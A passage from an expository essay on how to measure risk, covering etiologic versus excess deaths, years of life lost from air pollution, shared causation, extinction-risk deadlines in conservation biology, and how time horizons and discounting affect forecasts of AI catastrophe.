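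Counting etiologic cases has the opposite fault, because it ignores how much time the victims lost. In an example from Greenland and Robins, a machine gun kills a soldier at the Somme ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun caused his death, so he counts as one case whether the shell would have killed him ten seconds later or he would have lived another 70 years.

Two inherited diseases are a less contrived example of the same fault. Tay-Sachs disease kills in early childhood, while people with the gene for Huntington's disease usually live well into adulthood. Nearly all deaths in both groups are etiologic, so the two diseases are equally bad by this measure. The number of excess deaths by age 20 would clearly differ between them.

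Sometimes it matters only whether an outcome occurs, not when. A doctor who wants to know if a drug given during labour endangers babies cares whether the baby survives the delivery, not whether a death comes a few minutes earlier or later. Sometimes the cause of death matters more than its timing. Homeless people freezing to death is a social concern even if some of them would soon have died of the effects of alcoholism. Greenland and Robins conclude that no single measure is best in every situation, although they think epidemiologists neglect measures of time lost.

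### Why years lost are easier to count than victims

The number of years that a hazard takes from a population is easier to estimate than the number of people it kills early. Suppose two exposed people die at 60 and 70, and a good comparison group indicates that the deaths would otherwise have come at 70 and 80. The total loss is then twenty years, but the exposure may have taken ten years from each person, or it may have taken all twenty from one person and had no effect on the other, who would have died at 70 anyway.

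The total loss is 20 years in both cases, because it is the difference between the two sums of ages, 150 and 130, regardless of which unexposed lifespan belongs to which person. But the number of people killed early depends on that matching, which no one can observe. It is two in the first case and one in the second.

In the same example, the person who died at 60 lost either ten years or 20, and the person who died at 70 lost either ten or none. So researchers can estimate the total years lost but can't divide it by age at death. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, proves this and shows that they can't divide it by cause of death either, unless they make biological assumptions that data on deaths can't test. Even the estimate of the total assumes that the two groups are comparable and that the exposure never extends anyone's life.

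Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*, stress that better studies, even randomised trials, can't show how many deaths an exposure has brought forward. They note that everyone might die a little early, or most people might be unaffected while a few die much earlier.

British figures for air pollution show how far apart these possibilities can be. Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024), in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, cite a government committee's estimate that fine particles in the air had an effect on mortality in 2008 equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths. If the particles contributed to every death that year, the people who died lost about six months of life on average. If they contributed to only 29,000 deaths, the average loss among those people was 11.5 years. Either way, the total loss was roughly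 330,000 years of life.

### The dispute over premature deaths

Reports on air pollution usually give the number of "premature deaths". The standard method divides the death rate of people with high exposure by that of people with low exposure to get a ratio R, then attributes the fraction (R − 1)/R of deaths to the pollution. If exposure doubles the death rate, the method attributes half the deaths to it.

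The formula can badly understate the share of deaths that an exposure hastened. Greenland and Robins give an example in which an exposure halves everyone's remaining life and the death rate without it would be constant. The exposure doubles the death rate, so the formula gives 50%, although everyone died early. The excess fraction is 27% by the time an average unexposed lifetime has passed.

A World Health Organization project on air pollution in Europe led to a dispute about this. An article from the project reported that air pollution would cause an estimated 340,000 premature deaths in 2020 if policies didn't change. Morfeld and Erren (2016), in *Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants*, accepted that air pollution was a serious problem but objected to how the article converted death rates into numbers of deaths.

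The project's members replied that they were estimating etiologic deaths, since no deaths are excess when everyone dies. In a second letter, Morfeld and Erren agreed that excess deaths were meaningless here but denied that the formula counts etiologic ones. The project used an R of 1.064 for each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, which gives a share of 6.0% under the formula. If the death rate is 6.4% higher at every age, the true share of deaths that came early could range from 2.3% to 100%. (The letter gives 2.8% by mistake; its other figures fit 2.3%.) The standard figure might therefore be 94% too low or 164% too high.

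The lower limit is the widest gap at any age between the proportions dead in the exposed and unexposed groups, which is 2.3 percentage points with these death rates. At least that share of the exposed group must have died early, because without the exposure they would still have been alive at that age. The upper limit is 100% because everyone might have died slightly early. For the European projection, this gives a range from about 130,000 deaths to every death in the exposed population.

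Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants*, conceded most of this. They wrote that they had never meant to suggest that there were 340,000 identifiable victims, and that the number came from a European Commission report and was only an example. They added that people in the field had long known the limits of such counts. Several of them had worked on the British committee's 2010 report, according to which many more people probably share the burden than the count implies. They also agreed that years of life lost are a better measure than the number of deaths.

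The two sides ended up agreeing about the mathematics but still differed over how much harm the habit does. Morfeld and Erren considered the error widespread and wanted a correction, while Héroux and colleagues thought it was enough to interpret the numbers properly. The critics seem to be right about the phrase itself. Someone who reads "340,000 premature deaths" will picture 340,000 people who would otherwise have lived a good while longer, but the evidence doesn't favor that picture over one in which millions of people each lost a few months.

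Brunekreef, Miller and Hurley had already argued for something close to the second picture in *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved* (2007). Researchers can often identify the victims of accidents. But when an exposure only contributes to chronic disease, Brunekreef and colleagues thought it more reasonable to suppose that it contributes, to differing degrees, to the death of everyone exposed.

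Morfeld has taken the criticism much further. In a message quoted in *Be careful when estimating years of life lost*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, he calls most mainstream work on the global burden of disease scientifically unjustified because it breaks down the years lost by age and disease. Gelman replied that years of healthy life are still a good unit, and that the problem is quick ways of estimating them.

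The practical damage may also be limited. Rigaud and colleagues think that in many common situations different measures may rank hazards in the same order, provided that nobody compares one hazard's excess deaths with another's years lost. Hammitt and colleagues find that an economist valuing cleaner air needs only the average change in the death rate, not the number of deaths that came early, as long as nobody can tell in advance who stands to gain most.

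### When several causes are each enough

The same problem arises when other people, rather than natural causes, would eventually bring about the outcome. Suppose ten actors each have an independent 50% chance of releasing some dangerous technology, and one release is enough. The probability that it is released is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.90%. Without one of the actors it is 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.80%, so removing that actor lowers the eventual probability by about 0.1 percentage points, even though removing all ten would lower it to zero.

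| Actors remaining | Probability of a release | Fall from removing one more (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.90% | 0.10 |
| 9 | 99.80% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 |

The dilution formula also applies here, with other actors in place of later centuries. Each actor's effect is its own 50% probability multiplied by the probability that none of the others does the same thing. The ten separate effects add up to about one percentage point, although together the actors are responsible for all 99.9 percentage points.

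The reverse error occurs when an outcome requires two causes together. Some people get lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Removing either exposure would have prevented the disease, so these cases are counted in full against each. Greenland and Robins note that the shares of cancer due to smoking and to asbestos, among people exposed to both, can and do sum to more than 100%. If each responsible party paid its share, a victim could receive more than the total loss. How to divide the payment is a legal question, since the two exposures were equally necessary.

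The figure of 0.1 points also depends on the actors not influencing each other. If one actor's withdrawal makes the others more likely to go ahead with a release, the effect is even smaller. If its example instead lowers each of the other nine actors' chances from 50% to 40%, the probability of a release falls to 99.0%, a reduction about nine times as large. When there are many actors, one actor's influence over the others is likely to matter more than its own withdrawal.

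### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a claim of this kind about technology in general. The EA Forum's topic page *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development doesn't stop. If the conjecture is true and one laboratory declines to build something, another will eventually build it, with no limit on how long that takes.

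If the conjecture is true, a decision about a particular technology can change whether it ever exists only by affecting whether development continues. Anyone judging research by ΔE would then have to rate a careful laboratory and a reckless one equally. The only way to lower the eventual probability of a dangerous invention would be to end all research, and human extinction would count as a success by this measure because it would do that.

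Suppose that in each decade there is a 10% chance that somebody develops a certain weapon and a 1% chance that all research stops for good first. The probability that the weapon ever exists is then 10/11, or about 91%. If one group of researchers refuses to work on it and the 10% falls to 9%, the eventual probability falls by less than one percentage point, to 90%. But in the futures where the weapon does arrive, it arrives about nine years later on average.

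Nine years might be very valuable or nearly worthless, depending on what happens in them. If a vaccine or a treaty would otherwise have come five years after the weapon, it now comes four years before the weapon. The conjecture is about which capabilities people will eventually have, so it doesn't specify when they arrive, in what order, or who gets them first. Someone can accept it completely and still think that choosing what to develop next is among the most important decisions there are.

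The conjecture may also be too strong, because continued research doesn't by itself make an invention certain. For that, the invention's chances in successive periods have to add up to infinity, just as risks do. This is plausible for cheap, useful things that many people want, but less so for a capability that is very expensive, in little demand or under a lasting ban, because the chance of someone developing it in a given decade could shrink quickly. "It will happen anyway" is therefore a prediction about the other developers, and it needs evidence in each case.

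### Who caused it, and who could have stopped it

Under the "but-for" test of causation that lawyers often use, an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when several acts are each enough to produce the outcome. If a firing squad shoots an innocent prisoner, every soldier can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway, so under the test none of them caused the death.

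One repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient subset". *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) explains it with five people who push a car over a cliff when three would have been enough. No one person's effort was necessary, but each person belongs to a group of three that could have done it and would have failed without that person. All five therefore count as causes.

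With the ten actors above, the possible answers differ widely. Any one actor changes the probability of a release by 0.1 percentage points. It has about a 10% chance of being the first to release the technology, if all ten are equally likely to be first. It also has a 50% chance of releasing it at some point, which would make it a cause under the NESS test if all the releases happened together. A government deciding whether to shut down only one actor needs the 0.1-point figure, while the other two are more useful to a court assigning blame.

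Hiller and Heitzig want a measure of responsibility that comes in degrees, which the NESS test doesn't provide. They start from the idea that an act is a cause to the extent that it raised the probability of the outcome. On its own, this idea would again excuse the soldiers, since a prisoner facing nine other rifles is almost certain to die anyway. So they generally exclude assumptions about how likely other people are to act in a given way. They think such beliefs may affect how responsible the soldiers feel, but not how responsible they are.

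One way to follow this advice with the ten actors is to look at each combination of choices the others might make. If all the others hold back, a single actor raises the probability of a release from zero to 50%. That increase is a reasonable basis for holding the actor responsible, but a poor one for deciding how to spend a limited budget, because the others almost certainly won't all hold back, and money spent on stopping that one actor would achieve very little.

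Time doesn't weaken responsibility in this scheme. Someone who plants a bomb with a 50-year timer is as much the cause of the explosion as someone who uses a short fuse. Hiller and Heitzig therefore don't discount harm for happening later, although they allow for effects that die away on their own, as those of some pollutants do.

Measuring the effect of the group as a whole avoids much of the difficulty. Together, the ten actors make a difference of 99.9 percentage points, which is the relevant figure for a treaty that would bind all of them. That figure is little help in deciding what one actor should do without a treaty. The choice of group is also somewhat arbitrary. If an eleventh actor outside the treaty also has a 50% chance of releasing the technology, the effect of the other ten falls to about 50 points.

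### Caring about one's own difference

Comparing actions with what would otherwise have happened can encourage people to think of doing good as making a difference. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) think that wanting to make the biggest difference is often not the same as wanting the world to be as good as possible.

Suppose Abdullah and Jacinta both see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves a life. Comparing outcomes easily corrects her mistake, because the child would have been safer if she had stayed out. Greaves and colleagues therefore measure the difference a person makes by how much better the outcome is than it would have been if that person had done nothing.

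Even comparing an action with what would have happened otherwise can produce strange wishes. Suppose Jon is going to help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon wanted above all to make a large difference, he would hope for the severe landslide. His wish does no harm because he can't choose the severity. If he could, the extra deaths would count against the difference he made.

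People's preferences about the difference they make affect their actions when they are also averse to risk. Evie has $1,000 to give away. She believes that reducing the risk of extinction does the most good in expectation, but the chance that her money prevents extinction may be one in a trillion trillion. A health charity would almost certainly achieve something, so she prefers it as the safer choice. But it is safer only in terms of the difference she makes. If she were averse to risk in how the world turns out, she might well want to spend more on preventing catastrophes, though Greaves and colleagues say that this aversion could also lead her to spend less.

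They argue against Evie's kind of caution with a choice whose outcome depends on a fair coin flip. The numbers represent how good the world is, and the difference is relative to doing nothing.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Own difference if heads | Own difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Option A gives even chances of a world worth 10 and a world worth 20. Option B gives even chances of 10 and 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B has a 50% chance of making none, so a person sufficiently averse to that risk will choose A. If the value such a person places on a difference grows with its square root, they will choose A even if the 21 rises to nearly 40. (The paper's own figure works out at 22.5, which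 is a slip.)

The example also shows that changing the baseline can change what a cautious person chooses, even though it doesn't affect how actions rank by expected difference. Suppose instead that doing nothing would give a world worth 0 on heads and 10 on tails. A then makes a difference of 20 on heads and 0 on tails, while B makes a difference of 10 on heads and 11 on tails. The cautious person switches to B, although each option leads to the same worlds as before.

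When more than one person acts, the same caution can make the combined outcome worse. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which does no harm and saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects would succeed, so if both chose the risky project, they would be certain to save four lives between them. But each wants to be sure of having saved someone, so both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives but also do some harm.

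Well-meaning people can also fail to coordinate for ordinary reasons, such as mistaken beliefs about what others will do. Greaves and colleagues address this by proving that people who share the same beliefs about the facts and maximise the same expected value always have at least one stable combination of choices that no other combination is certain to improve on. Rio and Renzo's trouble comes instead from what they want. They would choose better if they were averse to risk in the difference they make together, but then it is hard to justify limiting the group to two people rather than including everyone.

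A similar problem affects people who dislike unknown probabilities. They may prefer a health programme with good trial data to work on existential risk, where the chance of success is mostly guesswork. This preference does not necessarily lead them to choose an option like A over one like B, but it can lead a group to an outcome certain to be worse than another they could have had.

The natural defence is that people want their lives to mean something. Someone who spends a career on a danger that never occurs, or that others would have dealt with, may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains a lot of behaviour, and they don't claim that every such preference is wrong. But they reply that it would be odd for people who seek meaning through benevolence to find more meaning in a policy they know to be worse for others. The defence is still available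 to anyone who openly wants something besides the good of the world, such as a doctor who would like to have cured at least a few people.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is quite sympathetic to this kind of caution but objects that the usual version treats a default option, such as doing nothing, as special without a good reason. The usual version may also recommend doing nothing most of the time, since nearly any action could backfire or set off a chain of unpredictable effects, and a person who stays with the default is never responsible for such a difference. And it can count against persuading other people to do things that are less risky from their own point of view.

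## Setting a deadline: the probability within a fixed period

Epidemiologists who count excess cases over a follow-up period are already using the simplest repair for the eventual-probability measure, which is to set a deadline. For a deadline n periods away, an action's score becomes

ΔC(a) = P(T ≤ n | a) − P(T ≤ n | b),

the cumulative risk by the deadline with the action minus the cumulative risk under the baseline.

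In the running example, the action lowers the cumulative risk by 5 percentage points with a deadline of one century and by 1.9 points with a deadline of ten centuries. With either deadline, the action scores better than doing nothing and much better than a reckless action, but the drawback is that someone has to choose the deadline.

### How conservation biologists use deadlines

No wild population lasts for ever, so biologists who want to protect one have to say how long they want it to last. The ecologist Gary White, in Colorado State University's *Population Viability Analysis* (2017), defines a population's viability as its chance of surviving for a set time, starting from its present size. To find the "minimum viable population", a concept that goes back to a 1981 paper by Mark Shaffer, a planner instead fixes the probability and the time span, such as 95% over 100 years, and works out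 how many animals are needed.

In White's simple model, every animal has a 50% chance each year of producing one offspring and, separately, a 50% chance of dying. Births balance deaths on average, but the population can still die out by chance. In 10,000 simulations, populations that began with 100 animals survived for 100 years 98.0% of the time, and populations that began with 20 survived 53.2% of the time.

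In this model, a population needs about 80 animals for a 95% chance of lasting 100 years, and about 750 for a 95% chance of lasting 1,000 years. No population is large enough to have a 95% chance of lasting forever, because a run of bad luck long enough to wipe it out is certain to come eventually. The planner therefore has to set a deadline to define a minimum viable population.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, uses deadlines to sort species by their risk of extinction. IUCN (2012) sets out five criteria, and a species qualifies for a category by meeting any one of them. Criterion E is the one that uses probabilities directly:

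| Category | Probability of extinction in the wild | Deadline | Equivalent constant risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | At least 50% | 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | 6.7% |
| Endangered | At least 20% | 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer | 1.1% |
| Vulnerable | At least 10% | 100 years | 0.1% |

(No deadline can exceed 100 years. The last column assumes deadlines of 10, 20 and 100 years.)

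This pattern of higher risks over shorter times dates from a 1991 proposal by Georgina Mace and Russell Lande, according to a history of the criteria from CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The categories are nested, since a species with a 50% risk over ten years must have at least a 20% risk over twenty.

Counting in generations gives slow breeders a much later deadline. If a generation lasts 25 years, the deadline for Critically Endangered is 75 years away, and a constant extinction risk of about 0.9% a year is enough to qualify. A mouse species would qualify only if its annual risk were about seven times as high.

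IUCN set the thresholds through wide consultation and admits that "no formal justification for these values exists". The other four criteria use warning signs, such as a steep decline or a population of fewer than 50 mature individuals, so assessors can list a species without estimating a probability.

A short deadline can also miss a slow threat. Many species that are likely to lose much of their range to climate change have short generations, so three generations may pass before their numbers fall much. IUCN (2022) acknowledges this concern in its guidelines but says that recent studies, including one of North American reptiles and amphibians, show that the criteria can identify species at risk from climate change.

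### What an experiment can observe

Biologists who study "evolutionary rescue", in which a declining population adapts in time to avoid extinction, have trouble matching their theory to their experiments. Gomulkiewicz, Krone and Remien (2017) explain in *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* that the theory concerns whether a population eventually dies out or persists indefinitely. But every experiment has to stop at some point, so the experimenter must decide how long a population has to last before it counts as rescued.

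They model a population with an average growth rate r and a reproductive variance v, which measures how much luck affects the number of offspring. The probability that a population of starting size x is extinct by time t is f(t)ˣ, where

ln f(t) = −(2r/v) / (1 − e^(−rt)).

Any population whose growth rate is zero or negative is certain to die out eventually. But if r is −0.2, v is 1 and the starting size is ten, the formula gives only a 10% chance of extinction by time 5. An experimenter who stopped then and looked only for extinctions would count about nine in ten of these populations as survivors.

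Gomulkiewicz and colleagues also compare two genetic types whose order changes with time. One grows slowly and steadily (r = 0.05, v = 0.254), while the other grows faster but depends more on luck (r = 0.1, v = 0.316). For a starting size of one, their formula gives these probabilities of extinction:

| By time | Slow and steady | Fast and variable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 20% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% |
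| 50 | 65% | 53% |
| Ever | 67% | 53% |

The fast type is more likely to die out early, but if it survives that period it soon becomes too numerous to die out easily. An experiment that ended at time 5 would favour the steady type. That suits someone who needs the population to last only that long, but someone who wants it to last indefinitely would do better with the fast type.

### How often the choice of measure matters

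Trouillier, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of population viability measures*, tested whether different measures of viability give different rankings. They simulated 4,574 virtual mammal species, which varied in body size, litter size, lifespan and other traits. They placed each species on three maps, with habitat covering 5%, 10% or 20% of the land, which made 13,722 scenarios. For each scenario they ran 100 simulations of 100 years and calculated eight measures:

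- the probability of extinction, the probability of ending below a threshold size, and the probability of dropping below that size at any point;
- the expected population size and the expected minimum size;
- two versions of the mean time to extinction;
- the growth rate.

The probability of extinction within 100 years was exactly 0 or 1 in 93.6% of the scenarios. In more than half, the population died out in every run. A deadline can therefore fail in the same way as the eventual probability, because a species that always dies out by year 20 gets the same score as one that always lasts until year 90. (A score of 0 doesn't mean complete safety either. With a true risk of 3%, a set of 100 runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing no extinctions.)

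Where two measures both gave usable values, they mostly ranked the scenarios similarly. Excluding the growth rate, the rank correlations ran from 0.65 to 0.88, so two measures put roughly 82% to 94% of pairs of scenarios in the same order. The growth rate had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability of extinction, so these two measures put about 54% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The growth rate doesn't depend on population size, and a large population can shrink for a century without disappearing.

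Trouillier and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure often won't change which management option looks best. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about real decisions. Measures that are highly correlated across hundreds of scenarios can still rank two closely matched plans differently. The correlations for the probability of extinction are also based on only the 6.4% of scenarios, fewer than 900, in which that probability was neither 0 nor 1. And the simulations compare different species with exactly known traits, whereas a manager might have to choose between restoring a wetland and controlling predators for one species, with poor data and a limited budget.

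### How a deadline can reverse a ranking

The main objection to deadlines is that they are arbitrary and can determine which option is judged better. For example, a permanent risk of 1% a year is less likely to cause the outcome than a one-off risk of 10% this year if the deadline is ten years away, but more likely if it is twenty years away.

| Deadline | Steady risk: 1% every year | One-off risk: 10% this year |
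|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 10% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 10% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 years | 18.2% | 10% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 10% |
| None | 100% | 10% |

The steady risk is better for any deadline up to ten years and worse for any later one. If these were the risks of two species with short generations, criterion E would classify both as Vulnerable, because the steady risk reaches 18.2% over 20 years, just short of the threshold for Endangered. Yet the species with the steady risk is certain to die out eventually, while the other has a 90% chance of lasting for ever.

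The same reversal can happen between actions. In the standing example, suppose a rival action does nothing this century but lowers the risk in every later century from 10% to 9%. With a deadline of one century, halving the present risk scores five points and the rival scores zero. With a deadline of ten centuries, halving the present risk scores 1.9 points and the rival scores 3.6. The rival scores higher for any deadline of six centuries or more.

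With a deadline, a delay also counts only if it moves the outcome past the deadline. If the deadline is 100 years away, delaying extinction from year 99 to year 101 counts as a complete success, but delaying it from year 5 to year 95 counts for nothing.

The choice of deadline often doesn't matter, because one option has a lower cumulative risk than the other at every date. It matters only when the two risk curves cross, and Trouillier and colleagues think no objective ranking is possible in that case. They ask whether the reader would accept a 1% higher risk of extinction at one time in exchange for a 1.1% lower risk one step later, and then whether a reduction of 2%, 5% or 10% would be enough. The answer depends on a person's attitude to risk. Trouillier and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their simulated population sizes so that others can calculate the risk for any deadline.

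Some deadlines are also less arbitrary than others. If a treaty expires in 20 years, or a government plans to review a policy in ten, the period until then is a natural one for judging the treaty or policy, as long as nobody treats the result as a conclusion about the long-term future.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Recent forecasts of AI catastrophe have used a wide range of time horizons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked the same question for three dates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a forecast for 2100 from the prediction website Metaculus.

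Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2025. Their survey included versions of a question with and without a time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the average answer for the next 100 years. Kestin and Soares give the answers to the version without a time limit, alongside those of their own audience at Harvard.

| Source | Outcome | Horizon | Answer |
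|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Catastrophe, for each of 24 kinds of AI risk | 5 years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians of 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians of 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Metaculus, in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Human extinction or near-extinction from any cause | 2100 | 5%, of which about 3 points from AI |
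| AI researchers, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Human extinction from AI | 100 years | Mean of 14.4% |
| AI researchers, in Kestin and Soares | Human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, in Kestin and Soares | The same | None | Median of about 50% |

The answers don't rise steadily as the period gets longer, partly because different people answered and the outcomes differ so much. In the five-year study, according to the University of Queensland (2026), a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction.

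The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show the effect of the horizon most clearly, because the outcome stays the same. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert forecasts imply a risk of catastrophe of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that for the rest of the century. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no expert holds exactly this view. The horizon also changes how much the speed of progress seems to matter. In these forecasts, a catastrophe by 2030 is about 12 times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, but a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is five times as likely.

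Grace and colleagues' survey shows a much smaller effect. According to AI Impacts, each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question at random, so the groups should be comparable. The mean probability for the next 100 years is only 1.8 percentage points below the mean for all time. AI researchers may think nearly all of the danger falls within a century, or many of them may have given a general impression of the danger and paid little attention to the time limit.

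People who disagree about a risk may also give closer estimates over a longer horizon. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12%. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The second question covered more outcomes, including very low well-being, so the longer horizon explains only part of why the estimates were closer.

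### Why undated forecasts are hard to score

The best-known individual forecasts often come without a date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's ten-year forecast alongside Hinton's 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's 20%, neither of which has a deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* gives it as about 50%. Without knowing which periods and outcomes he meant, a reader can't tell whether he changed his mind or answered two different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation.

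Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened. If a forecast says a catastrophe will happen by 2036, and 2036 ends without one, the forecast was wrong. A forecast with no deadline can never be proved wrong, because the catastrophe could still happen later. It would be proved right if the catastrophe happened, but if that catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

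Readers also can't tell from an undated forecast how it should change as time passes. Suppose two people each put the eventual probability at 10%, but one thinks all the danger lies in the next decade and the other thinks it is spread over a thousand years. If the decade passes safely, the first person's estimate should drop to zero and the second's should hardly change.

Adding a date does little to help test forecasts that give catastrophe a low probability. If no catastrophe happens by 2036, someone who gave it a 90% chance will look badly wrong. But that result would be only 1.1 times as likely if the true risk had been 1% as if it had been 10%, so it would barely help to choose between those two forecasts. The survival of one endangered species also proves little, but conservation biologists can check whether more species die out in the higher categories of the Red List than in the lower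 ones. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because there is only one human species. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions can't be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once".

### Whether governments should use the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should disregard these forecasts even when they have dates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and the record of smaller ones. Extinction by AI has no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a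 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, was 0.38%.

When forecasters disagree about a rare event, a good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. So a forecaster could give one-in-a-million events a 1% probability for an entire career without anyone noticing.

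This argument is strongest for very small probabilities. By the paper's approximation, the number of forecasts needed under the first rule is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will give. Someone who never went below 20% would be detectable after several hundred forecasts. But that person might be accurate about elections and exaggerate only about AI, and then no number of election forecasts would reveal the problem.

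Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it should explain burdensome policies to the public. They prefer policies that do some good whether the risk is high or negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

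One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. AI Impacts makes the related point that every decision to hurry or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. These are good reasons not to treat an unreliable estimate as zero, but they don't make the estimate reliable, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the survey's figures as rough.

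Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a single probability of doom doesn't include a baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is that nobody tries to deflect it. For AI, the baseline is much less clear, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of building products people want to buy. A forecast of 10% by 2100 might already assume a lot of safety work, or even the policy the government is considering.

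Dated forecasts of smaller events avoid some of these difficulties, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting nearer milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. People will be able to check those answers, and enough such answers would show who tends to exaggerate or play down the dangers of AI.

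## Counting how long it takes: waiting times and discounting

An analyst can avoid choosing a deadline by scoring the time T until the catastrophe. The simplest score is the expected waiting time, E[T], which is the average of T over all possible futures. Another is the expected discounted loss, E[β^T], where the discount factor β is between zero and one. A catastrophe in the first period counts as a loss of β, one in the second as β², and so on. If the catastrophe never happens, the loss is zero. Both scores improve with any delay, however short.

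In the running example with a permanent 10% risk per century, humanity survives an average of nine full centuries before the one with the catastrophe. With the action, it has a 95% chance of surviving the present century, and if it does, it can expect nine more. The average is then 0.95 × (1 + 9) = 9.5. The action therefore adds half a century of expected survival, even though it doesn't change the probability that the catastrophe eventually occurs.

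For the discounted loss, take β = 0.9 per century and call the loss without the action L. There is a 10% chance of a catastrophe this century, which counts as 0.9. Otherwise the world faces the same prospects one century later, so

L = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × L,

which gives L = 0.474. With the action, the loss is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.450.

These numbers are also probabilities. Suppose that in each century there is a 10% chance that some unrelated event makes the catastrophe irrelevant. The chance that T centuries pass without that event is 0.9^T, so 0.474 is the probability that the catastrophe comes first. Discounting therefore works like a deadline whose date nobody knows. Amsler, in *The Ruin Problem with a Finite Time Horizon*, compares it to fog, which limits how far one can see without a sharp edge. He converts a discount factor into a "time horizon" of β/(1 − β) periods,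 which is nine centuries when β is 0.9. (Researchers on AI agents use the same discounting to measure how easily an agent can reach a given state.)

Discounting has no sharp cutoff, so moving extinction from year 99 to year 101 no longer counts as a complete success. But the choice of β can still decide which action ranks higher, just as the choice of deadline can. The earlier rival action does nothing this century and lowers the risk in every later century from 10% to 9%. It raises the average number of full centuries survived to 10, compared with 9.5 for halving the present risk. Halving the present risk has the lower discounted loss if β is below about 0.92, and the rival does if β is above that.

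### When the average wait misleads

If there is any chance that the catastrophe never happens, the expected waiting time is infinite, so a world with a 95% chance of lasting forever gets the same score as a world with a 5% chance. The eventual probability distinguishes those two worlds. It is the same for any two worlds that are certain to end, but their expected waiting times usually differ. The discounted loss distinguishes the worlds in both cases.

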